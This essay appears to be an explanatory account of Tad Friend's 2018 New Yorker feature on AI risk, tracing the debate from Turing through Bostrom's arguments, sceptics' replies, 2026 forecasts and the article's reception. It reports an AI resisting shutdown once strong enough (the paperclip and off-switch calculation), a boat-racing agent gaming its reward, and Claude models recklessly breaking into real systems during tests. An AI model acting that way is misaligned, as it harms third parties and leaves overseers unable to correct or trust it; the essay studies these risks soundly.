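# Tad Friend's New Yorker feature "How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?"

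## What is the article, and what debate did it enter?

"How Frightened Should We Be of A.I.?" is a feature article by the American journalist Tad Friend that *The New Yorker* published in May 2018. It covers the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity. Some of the best-known people in the dispute, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, feared that people would build machines more capable than themselves and lose control of them. Others, many of them working AI researchers, thought the fear premature or confused. According to the article's subtitle, thinking about AI "can help clarify what makes us human—for better and for worse." The wording is from Kumar (2018), *FLI May, 2018 Newsletter*, a bulletin of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology.

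This account was written without consulting the article's text. It relies on what other people wrote about Friend and his work, and on histories, press reports and first-hand writing from the debate.

Friend, a generalist, joined the magazine's staff in 1998 and writes its "Letter from California". Dartmouth's biography of him lists portraits of Musk, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and the investor Sam Altman, and pieces on AI and plant-based meat. In The Politic's *Interview with Tad Friend, Staff Writer for The New Yorker*, he says that he may spend four or five months reporting a long story and another month writing it. He most likes to write about one person at the centre of an activity that is itself central to some larger world. When he began working on the Andreessen piece, the jargon of venture capital baffled him so much that he asked people to slow down. He also says that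 he looks forward to an AI that can write a bad version of a story for him to fix.

Friend had already written about fear of AI in his profile of Sam Altman, published in the issue of October 10, 2016. Altman then ran Y Combinator, a company that trains and funds start-ups, and later became chief executive of the AI laboratory OpenAI. The profile was titled "Adding a Zero" in print and "Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny" online, according to Lashinsky (2016), in *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*. Lashinsky recommended the profile highly and took Altman to be, among other things, a defender of humanity against destructive AI. The local news site SFist (2016) opened its item on the profile with Altman's prediction of an apocalypse caused by AI. So at least some of Friend's readers had encountered this fear a year and a half before the 2018 feature, though as part of a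 portrait of one odd and ambitious man.

### The vocabulary of the debate

People on both sides used a handful of terms that ordinary readers in 2018 could not be expected to know.

Narrow AI is built for one task or a limited range of tasks. One example is AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, which beat Lee Sedol, the best player of the previous decade, at the board game Go in 2016 but could not have played bridge. Conn (2015), reviewing the field for the Future of Life Institute in *From The New Yorker*, described all current AI as narrow. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), by contrast, is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can. One AGI could draft a contract, find the fault in a computer program and plan a chemistry experiment.

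A superintelligence is an intellect that goes further, far exceeding the best human minds in nearly every field. Bostrom writes, in a passage the AI researcher Yorick Wilks quotes in a sceptical lecture, that such intellects "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". The breadth matters because, as Wilks (2019) points out in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, computers have long outdone people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, and nobody calls a pocket calculator superintelligent. A superintelligence would outdo the best physicists at physics, the best diplomats at diplomacy, and so on through most fields.

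One possible route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, so ability grows rapidly. If the first redesign took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns would fit inside two years. Nothing guarantees that the intervals would shrink like that, and people disagree on this point. Those who expect a fast takeoff think AI would go from about human level to far beyond it in days or months, while those who expect a slow one think this would take years or decades, long enough for governments and companies to notice and respond.

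Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as an equation:

dI/dt = O/R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power" (roughly, the skill and effort going into improving the system) and R is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. R can vary along the way. Wilks likes Bostrom's comparison with a jigsaw puzzle, which goes quickly at the edges, slowly in the middle and quickly again when few pieces remain. If the machine does the work of improving itself, O grows in proportion to I, and with R constant the machine's intelligence doubles at regular intervals, which are short if R is small. If each gain makes the next one harder, so that R also rises in proportion to I, intelligence grows at a constant rate. Wilks calls the equation decorative because neither O nor R seems to be a function of time that anyone could integrate. He is right that it can't be used by itself to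 predict anything, but it does show that the two camps differ over how R behaves as machines improve.

The control problem is how people could keep a system more capable than themselves from acting against their interests. The obvious safeguard is an off switch, which works on a machine that cannot anticipate its use. A more capable machine with a task to finish might foresee that someone will try to switch it off and act first to prevent it.

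Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend, and an actual failure of alignment had been reported by 2018. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a *New York Times* article, describes a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The designers presumably wanted it to race, but it collected the points while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats.

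The last term is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Conn credits Bostrom with introducing the concept. A large enough asteroid is the standard natural example. A war that killed millions but left the survivors able to rebuild would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. The 2025 paper *Extinction of the human species* uses several of these terms to describe what it calls the most discussed route from AI to extinction. In this scenario, people build an AGI that is not fully aligned, it treats human oversight as an obstacle to get around, and humanity dies out because the AGI is indifferent to human survival.

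### From Turing's broadcast to the summer of 2018

The idea is about as old as the working computer. On May 15, 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk on BBC radio called "Can Digital Computers Think?" If a machine could think, he said, it might do so more intelligently than people, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments, he said, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He thought the danger was remote, but that if it came at all, it would come within a thousand years.

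Probably few people heard Turing's talk, one of five by computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, cites an estimated audience of about 90,000 for a Third Programme broadcast two years earlier. Apart from Turing, the speakers repeatedly assured listeners that the new machines were not "electronic brains". Jones found only one review of Turing's talk, by a writer who said the idea of a thinking machine did not frighten him but disliked it as an abuse of words. According to the Turing Archive's *Can digital computers think?*, a typescript of the talk survives but no recording does. It is debatable how seriously Turing meant such remarks. An essay from Oxford University Press (2018) interprets them as making fun of both dystopian and utopian predictions.

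Turing had said little in the broadcast about how machines would surpass people. I. J. Good, chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, proposed a mechanism in 1965. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Gizmodo, quoting the passage for a general audience, ended the quotation there. An excerpt from Bostrom's later book, on the e-book site Bookmate, includes the rest of the sentence, in which Good already raised the control problem by adding the condition that the machine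 be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

For the next few decades the idea appeared mainly in fiction and on the edges of research. Funding for AI dried up when results fell short of promises. According to Longreads (2015), three people kept the idea alive through the 1980s and 1990s: the novelist Vernor Vinge, who popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which machines surpass people, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the engineer Ray Kurzweil. In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, published a darker version in *Wired*, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warned of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, whose title echoes Good, followed in 2013. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that the share of newspaper articles on AI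 expressing fear of losing control of it had more than tripled since the 1980s, though some of the data behind its trends were sparse.

In 2014, Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He had set out to write about all existential risks, natural and man-made, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the book's main subject. The book reached readers beyond philosophy departments largely because of its prominent admirers. On August 2, 2014, Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also praised it, and Wilks lists the physicist Stephen Hawking among its admirers. Four years later, Metz judged the book's effect on the discussion outsized and noted that some would call it fear-mongering.

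In 2015, worry about AI, which had been a matter for books, began to attract money and institutions. That January the Future of Life Institute brought researchers together in Puerto Rico to press for work on AI safety, and Musk, Hawking and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on AI's effects on society. Musk gave the institute $10 million that year, and Conn writes that the conference helped launch the research programme he backed. He also helped found OpenAI in 2015, with the stated aim of creating superintelligence under safeguards.

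*The New Yorker* took up the subject in November 2015, two and a half years before Friend's feature. *The doomsday invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015) profiled Bostrom and asked in its subtitle whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction". Conn, whose institute had Bostrom on its scientific advisory board, recommended the profile for its account of him and of what AI might bring. She quotes a passage in which Khatchadourian explains that Bostrom did not think doomsday was imminent and that his interest in it was "like an insurance agent's", because extinction would be a nearly infinite loss and even a tiny reduction in its likelihood would be enormously valuable. The profile also mentions the Puerto Rico meeting and quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the institute's founders. Bostrom's website still links to the profile, labelled "old".

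Advances in the laboratories soon made the subject more urgent. On January 27, 2016, DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. Leading researchers had expected such a program to take another decade. Two weeks earlier, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, had said that one probably didn't exist. Within months, AlphaGo also beat Lee Sedol. It was still narrow AI, but according to Metz, many researchers, including the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI, believed that the kind of self-learning behind it could lead to superintelligence.

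In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute gathered many of the field's leaders at Asilomar, in California, where geneticists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of their work. LeCun, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Bostrom attended. A moderator asked nine panellists in turn whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone before Musk answered yes; he said "No" and got a knowing laugh. Later that year Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a book for general readers about possible futures with advanced AI.

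By then the argument had also reached people who didn't read books on AI or conference reports, through a public dispute between Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. In July 2017 Zuckerberg, answering questions in a live video, called Musk's views on AI "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". Metz later found that Zuckerberg had invited Musk to dinner at his house in Palo Alto on November 19, 2014, where LeCun and other Facebook colleagues tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong. Musk didn't change his mind. A few weeks later he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of good AI researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

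Metz published that story on June 9, 2018, so readers of Friend's article in May knew about the public insults but could not have read about the dinner in the press. There was also general unease about technology companies that spring. Congress had questioned Zuckerberg for two days in April about data privacy and misinformation, and more than 4,000 Google employees had signed a petition against their company's AI contract with the Pentagon. On May 15, Tegmark debated the future of AI with the computer scientist Andrew Ng and the investor Jim Breyer at a Microsoft summit for chief executives. Allan Dafoe, who worked on the governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told Metz that people could now discuss the risks without seeming lost in science fiction. But in March, after a heated debate at a conference in Palm Springs, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial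 Intelligence, had said that among AI scientists the case for worrying now about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument".

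## What did the worried and the sceptical argue, and how have their arguments fared?

The argument that Etzioni called fringe is mostly Bostrom's, and he had worked out its main parts well before his 2014 book. He argued that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous even if it didn't hate people or suddenly rebel.

### From paperclips to the control problem

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. It turns the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom picked paperclips because they are arbitrary, and any goal that omits something people care about would also serve as an example.

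The argument begins with the claim that ability and goals can vary independently, which Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. A machine could be brilliant at metallurgy, logistics and bargaining and use all of it to make paperclips, without ever concluding that paperclips don't matter. To illustrate, Bostrom borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. We might call him irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. The thesis is only about which combinations of ability and goals are possible, and Bostrom does not conclude from it that all of them are equally easy to build.

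The next claim is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay running and gain resources. Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of goals: survival, keeping the same goal, better thinking, better technology and more resources. If people switch the paperclip machine off, it makes no more paperclips. If they change its goal to staples, the world will contain fewer paperclips, which is a loss by its current goal. The machine could make more paperclips with more steel, energy and computing power, and it could also use the matter in people's bodies.

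Giving a machine a modest goal does not obviously limit the resources it will seek. Bostrom considers a machine that must make just 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them, has a small doubt d about whether they meet the specification, and can halve the doubt with each check. The nth check raises its chance of success by d/2ⁿ, which is never zero. If nothing else counts, the machine therefore always does better to check again than to stop, and more checking equipment is always better than less. If each check carries a penalty c, the machine stops once d/2ⁿ falls below c. Bostrom likewise says that the machine goes on acquiring resources only if doing so has no relevant downside for it.

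A more capable machine could therefore resist correction without any malice. A small calculation (not Bostrom's own) shows why capability matters. Suppose the machine would make N paperclips on average if it kept running, and people will switch it off with probability q if it does nothing. An attempt to stop them works with probability s, and if it fails they are certain to switch the machine off. Doing nothing yields (1 − q)N paperclips on average and resisting yields sN, so resisting produces more when s is greater than 1 − q. If q is one in ten, the attempt needs a better than 90% chance of success. A weak machine has no such chance, so it cooperates, but a much stronger one might, and it would then resist even though its goal had not changed. In a passage that Wilks quotes from the 2014 book, Bostrom predicts that a machine will cooperate while it is weak and strike without warning when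 it is strong enough. If he is right, years of good behaviour are poor evidence that a machine is safe.

By the same reasoning, a machine that starts out with a friendly goal has reason to keep it. In 2003 Bostrom thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons. But a friendly goal is hard to state. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, repeats an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

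Musk's best-known warning, a 2014 tweet comparing AI with nuclear weapons, conveys how large he thought the danger was but not how it would come about. The comparison may mislead, since a nuclear weapon does nothing until somebody decides to use it. Brundage complained that the press mischaracterised Bostrom and his endorsers. Many op-eds answered Musk and Gates by pointing to the limits of existing AI, when the claim was that the control problem is hard enough to need work decades in advance.

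Tegmark's *Life 3.0* describes a dozen possible outcomes, including a peaceful society of people and machines, a superintelligence that keeps people like zoo animals, and a surveillance state that bans AI research. He asks readers which they would want. That is a question about values, so even someone who rejects every step of the paperclip argument could find it worth answering.

### Four sceptics and the replies to them

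The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the worried have mistaken a trait of primates for a trait of intelligence. Natural selection gave humans reasoning together with goals such as dominating rivals, but, as Pinker writes in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." Bostrom agrees, and his orthogonality thesis is nearly the same claim. He argues that a machine would pursue resources because they are useful, even if it had no urge to dominate. Pinker's objection therefore applies to the robots in films but not to the paperclip machine.

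Pinker makes a better argument, that the paperclip story refutes itself. He says it requires people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough not to test it, and a machine clever enough to transmute elements but too stupid to understand an instruction. But a machine could understand what its makers meant and still pursue the goal they actually gave it, just as a good tax lawyer understands what the legislature meant and looks for the loophole anyway. Pinker's point about testing is harder to dismiss. He points out that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their highs in the early twentieth century, as engineers and governments learned from accident statistics. But that method works only if the accidents are small enough to learn from and a machine can't pass the tests merely because it is still weak.

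Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argues in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (2017) that AI has developed much more slowly than people predicted, which leaves time to build in checks at each stage. He quotes Google's Eric Schmidt, who suggested that people would notice a dangerous machine and turn it off. Schmidt assumes that the off switch would still work, which Bostrom disputes.

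Shermer also borrows a chain of conditions from the engineer Alan Winfield. People must build human-level AI, it must come to understand itself fully, it must succeed in improving itself, it must start consuming resources, and people must fail to shut it down. If each condition has a 50% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance of all five is about 3%. At 90% each, it is about 59%. Listing five conditions therefore doesn't by itself show that the risk is small, and even 3% would be a frightening chance of losing everyone. Shermer's remaining objection is that a machine that "wants" something must have emotions. Bostrom had already answered this by pointing out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody says they have a drive to do it.

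Yorick Wilks (2017), in *Will There Be Superintelligence and Would It Hate Us?*, calls superintelligence an "unsubstantiated hypothesis" that belongs more to science fiction than to AI. One reply, *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, appeared in Shermer's own magazine, *Skeptic*. It starts from the premise that nothing about the brain is magical, so people could eventually build machines with all its abilities. That makes human-level machines plausible, but it doesn't show that they would far surpass people, let alone quickly.

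In his later lecture, Wilks asks why a machine able to override its programming would keep a fixed goal, and complains that Bostrom never explains this. Bostrom had already explained it twice. In 2003 he compared the machine to a true friend, who would not try to turn himself into somebody who wants to hurt you. Wilks makes a stronger point when he says that Bostrom pictures AI as inference serving explicit goals, a design far less central in the age of machine learning. Bostrom's 2003 paper similarly limits the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and allows that humans may not have one. The leading systems of 2026 first learn from enormous amounts of human writing and then take instructions in ordinary language. It is unclear whether they have anything that should be called a final goal.

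Etzioni mainly argued that the danger is remote. In March 2016 the AAAI, the field's American professional association, asked 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf when we will achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. Etzioni considered anything over 25 years beyond the foreseeable horizon.

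Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), replied that Etzioni had asked about dates but drawn a conclusion about danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was worried even though he had himself answered "more than 25 years". Bostrom writes explicitly in his book that his argument does not depend on a breakthrough being near. He had also surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about danger, and more than half of those who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. Inverse quotes Etzioni calling the long-range worry reasonable to think about "in the 50-year-plus, 100-year-plus time frame". The two sides were therefore closer than their headlines suggested and disagreed mainly about when the work should start.

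### The dates moved closer

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and colleagues, gives the fullest picture of what researchers expected just before Friend's article. Grace's team surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 answered. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that within 45 years, or by about 2061, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The respondents disagreed widely. Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that several experts were practically certain of strong AI by 2035, while others gave it a chance of 20% or less by 2100.

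The ten years in Etzioni's first category ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence, as the fellows had predicted. But many other advances came sooner than expected. In 2020 Etzioni published a list of warning signs that AGI was near, which the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni* summarises. The signs included self-driving cars, AI doctors and success at limited versions of Turing's test such as Winograd schemas, puzzles in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models have since mastered these puzzles. Pinker's 2019 description of AI as limited to problems that need no stepwise or abstract reasoning is no longer accurate.

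METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the time horizon on largely software tasks was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks and found it doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly a tenfold increase in a year. Models have done less well on work that calls for judgment. METR had models design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

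The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called "AI 2027", has become much more alarmed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. A few months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their reason is METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. Outsiders can't examine the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The group has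 also overestimated the pace of AI progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Most forecasters erred the other way. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Shermer's premise of slow progress has therefore fared badly, as has Etzioni's advice to leave the matter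 for later generations.

Fast progress is not yet an intelligence explosion, and Brundage's review collected reasons to doubt one that still matter. The economist Robin Hanson thought that intelligence is many separate skills and that no single improvement would raise them all, so no one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might stop machines from improving past some point, perhaps the same one that limits people. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the recent evidence as a strong reason to expect AI research to become fully automatic sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect runaway growth afterwards. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power for experiments. This rules out the strictest versions of the view that such a shortage would hold progress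 back, though one could still come later. In Bostrom's equation, optimization power has clearly gone up, but nobody knows how recalcitrance will change.

### Conduct in real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) provides some evidence on whether capable machines would behave as Bostrom expected. It covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

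This supports part of the 2014 argument. The models did harm without malice while pursuing a task that people had given them, like OpenAI's boat-racing program but with real victims. It doesn't support the rest of the argument, because Anthropic's findings include no case of a machine protecting itself from shutdown, defending its goals or gathering resources for later, and these systems were not superintelligent. A person who believed the simulation story might have done some of the same things.

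The incidents are evidence both for and against Pinker's view. He expected testing to catch dangerous behaviour before it mattered, but the harm happened during the tests. He also wrote that an AI without human cooperation would be "an impotent brain in a vat", but a configuration error took the place of deliberate cooperation. In his favour, people found and published the failures, which is how the safety culture he describes is supposed to work.

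### Dissent in 2026

The most developed sceptical argument no longer depends on the danger being far away. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, and METR's results on judgment fit that view.

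Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in an earlier essay, "AI as Normal Technology", that AI would be adopted slowly. They had looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most ran on statistical methods decades old. Self-driving cars, they argued, took more than twenty years because each round of learning had to be safe before the next could be larger. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. It adds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years may reflect how inefficiently machines learned at the time.

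Both may be right about different places. Hospitals and courts can adopt AI slowly while AI companies, which face little regulation and know their own products well, adopt each new model at once. If an intelligence explosion happens, it will start inside those companies, where the argument from slow adoption is weakest. That argument is stronger about what happens afterwards, when a capable system has to deal with factories, laws and other people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accordingly want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Bostrom's priority was to solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligent machine.

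## Did the article help bring the debate to general readers?

Friend's article could have helped bring this dispute to general readers by reaching many of them or by changing what they thought. Specialists may also have noticed it, which would be easier to document but would tell us little about ordinary readers. No known study measures the article's effect on anyone, and no published letters about it, syllabi that assign it or scholarly discussions of it have come to light.

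### Who read it and who noticed

*The New Yorker* is a general magazine, so its subscribers had the chance to read the piece, but how many did is unknown. Each year the magazine ranks its most-read online stories by engaged time, the minutes people spend actively scrolling through a text. Poynter (2018), the site of a journalism institute, covers eight of the 25 stories on the 2018 list. Friend's is not among them, though it could be one of the other 17. Rick Edmonds, who wrote the Poynter piece, complains that such lists favour very long stories, so a long feature like Friend's had a fair chance of making the list if it held its readers. The ranking doesn't count people who read the magazine in print.

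There is better evidence that people who worked on AI noticed the article. Kumar put it first under "FLI in the News" in the Future of Life Institute's May 2018 newsletter, with only its subtitle as a description. The section also lists a roundup of AI books that praises Tegmark's and a Yahoo Finance story that quotes him on killer drones. An institute that tracks its own press has good reason to list a *New Yorker* feature whether or not it likes the piece. The listing therefore shows that the institute knew of the article within about a month, but not that it approved of the article or that the article influenced anyone.

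A second listing is stronger evidence because it came from outside the safety movement. Sebastian Ruder, a researcher in language technology, wrote a fortnightly newsletter for people in his field. One issue from about the same time, *Fast.ai; Google IO; Semantic segmentation, object detection, network graph overviews*, recommends Friend's article at the top of a section called "Perspectives on AI". Ruder gave no opinion of it either, but listed it with an essay on people and machines working in pairs, an interview with the computer scientist Judea Pearl and an *Atlantic* article arguing that society was unprepared for AI. General readers therefore had at least two long magazine pieces on the dangers of AI to choose from that month.

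The article is missing from *The Alignment Newsletter #6* (Shah, 2018), dated May 14. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, had started the newsletter to summarise new alignment research (EA Forum, *Alignment Newsletter*). The issue includes some news, such as a proposed Senate commission and a self-driving car service in Texas. But there is no reason to expect a research digest to cover a magazine feature, so the article's absence means little.

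Teachers sometimes assign *New Yorker* features. In spring 2018, a Columbia University course on AI safety listed Nathan Heller's 2016 article "If Animals Have Rights, Should Robots?" as optional reading for a class on the moral status of machines. That autumn, the University of Virginia ran a seminar for 15 students from any major, close to the readership Friend might have hoped for. The seminar's syllabus, *How will Artificial Intelligence change Humanity?* (Evans, 2018), makes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* one of two main books for the first half, so the students would get his argument directly. It lists Tegmark's *Life 3.0* as a likely choice for the second half and doesn't mention Friend, though David Evans also assigned weekly articles that he posted elsewhere.

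### What readers already thought

Many general readers had already heard that AI might be dangerous, so a modest readership would not have been enough to make the article important. *Smithsonian* magazine's April 2018 issue included a set of imagined AI futures by Stephan Talty, which drew more comment than any of the issue's other predictions, according to the magazine's *Discussion of our April Issue*. One reader wrote on Facebook that a benevolent AI could bring a golden age, but "A malicious one could kill us all." Another objected that she wanted to keep cooking her own food.

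People had also picked up ideas about AI from films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a survey in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. In a 2016 CBS survey, only 19% said they had seen none of several films about AI, such as *The Terminator*. A magazine writer in 2018 was therefore often correcting or refining a fear that readers already had. That is useful, but it makes the effect of any one article very hard to isolate.

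The best measurements of the trend before 2018 come from Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016, and kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant to AI and how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. One of the listed fears was losing control of powerful AI systems.

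Fast and Horvitz counted a fear as present if even one of the three workers marked it. To test this rule, they themselves checked paragraphs on military uses of AI. About 80% of the paragraphs with at least one vote did express the concern. Requiring two votes made every label correct but missed 41% of the genuine cases. The looser rule made sense because the fears were rare. In thirty years of the newspaper, they found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI, fewer than eight a year.

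The threefold rise in this fear's share of AI articles is only a rough estimate, because the baseline covers just 1986 to 1989, and a few mislabelled paragraphs from those years could change that figure a good deal. The evidence that the fear became more common is stronger. Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labels and ran it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence, and the fear increased there too. Articles about AI had also multiplied since 2009, so the number of warnings grew faster than their share.

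All of this happened before Friend's article, which therefore joined a trend that was well under way. But the newspaper's optimistic articles about AI outnumbered its pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* cites another analysis that also did not find news coverage of AI to be negative. A long magazine feature that took the danger seriously could still have been new to someone who mostly read about driverless cars and medical diagnosis.

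Other people were also addressing the general public about AI that year. The *FLI June, 2018 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2018) announced the release of Tegmark's TED Talk on the risks and opportunities of AI, and the institute had begun a podcast series on alignment in April. If a poll had found Americans more worried about AI in December 2018 than in April, nobody could have said how much of the change was due to Friend's article, Tegmark's talk, the *Atlantic* or the news.

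### Can reading change minds?

Researchers can get around this problem by running an experiment in which they choose what people read. Nobody has run one on Friend's article, but Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran one on similar material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from three published articles. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 of 900 participants.

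Hou and colleagues were mainly interested in wording. Four of their five reading packets explained either language models or recommendation systems in neutral terms, with or without phrases that make software sound human, such as saying that models "think". When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured these phrases having no effect on 12 of the 13 opinions they measured and was inconclusive on the other.

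The fifth packet, which they called "Doomsday", is closer to the present question. It contained unedited excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and other grave harms from AI, one of which compared AI's coming power with that of nuclear weapons, much as Musk had in 2014. The 97 people who read it came away thinking less well of AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if opinions changed than if they didn't. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and about 37 for safety testing. (A Bayes factor tells us how sure to be that opinions moved, but not how far.)

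The result was inconclusive for readers' opinions on whether people will lose control of AI, the fear at the centre of the dispute. Where the evidence was clear, their opinions about who is responsible for AI's harms and about AI replacing workers changed little or not at all. So these readers did not simply become gloomier about everything after reading an alarming text.

The result on society is more solid than the one on safety testing. Hou and colleagues had no control group and compared the Doomsday readers' answers only with their own earlier ones. For safety testing, they also asked different questions the second time, in the same order for everyone, so some of the apparent change could come from the questions. The result on society rests on a single general question about whether AI's effect is positive or negative, but it is too strong for chance to be a plausible explanation. Some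 readers may still have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

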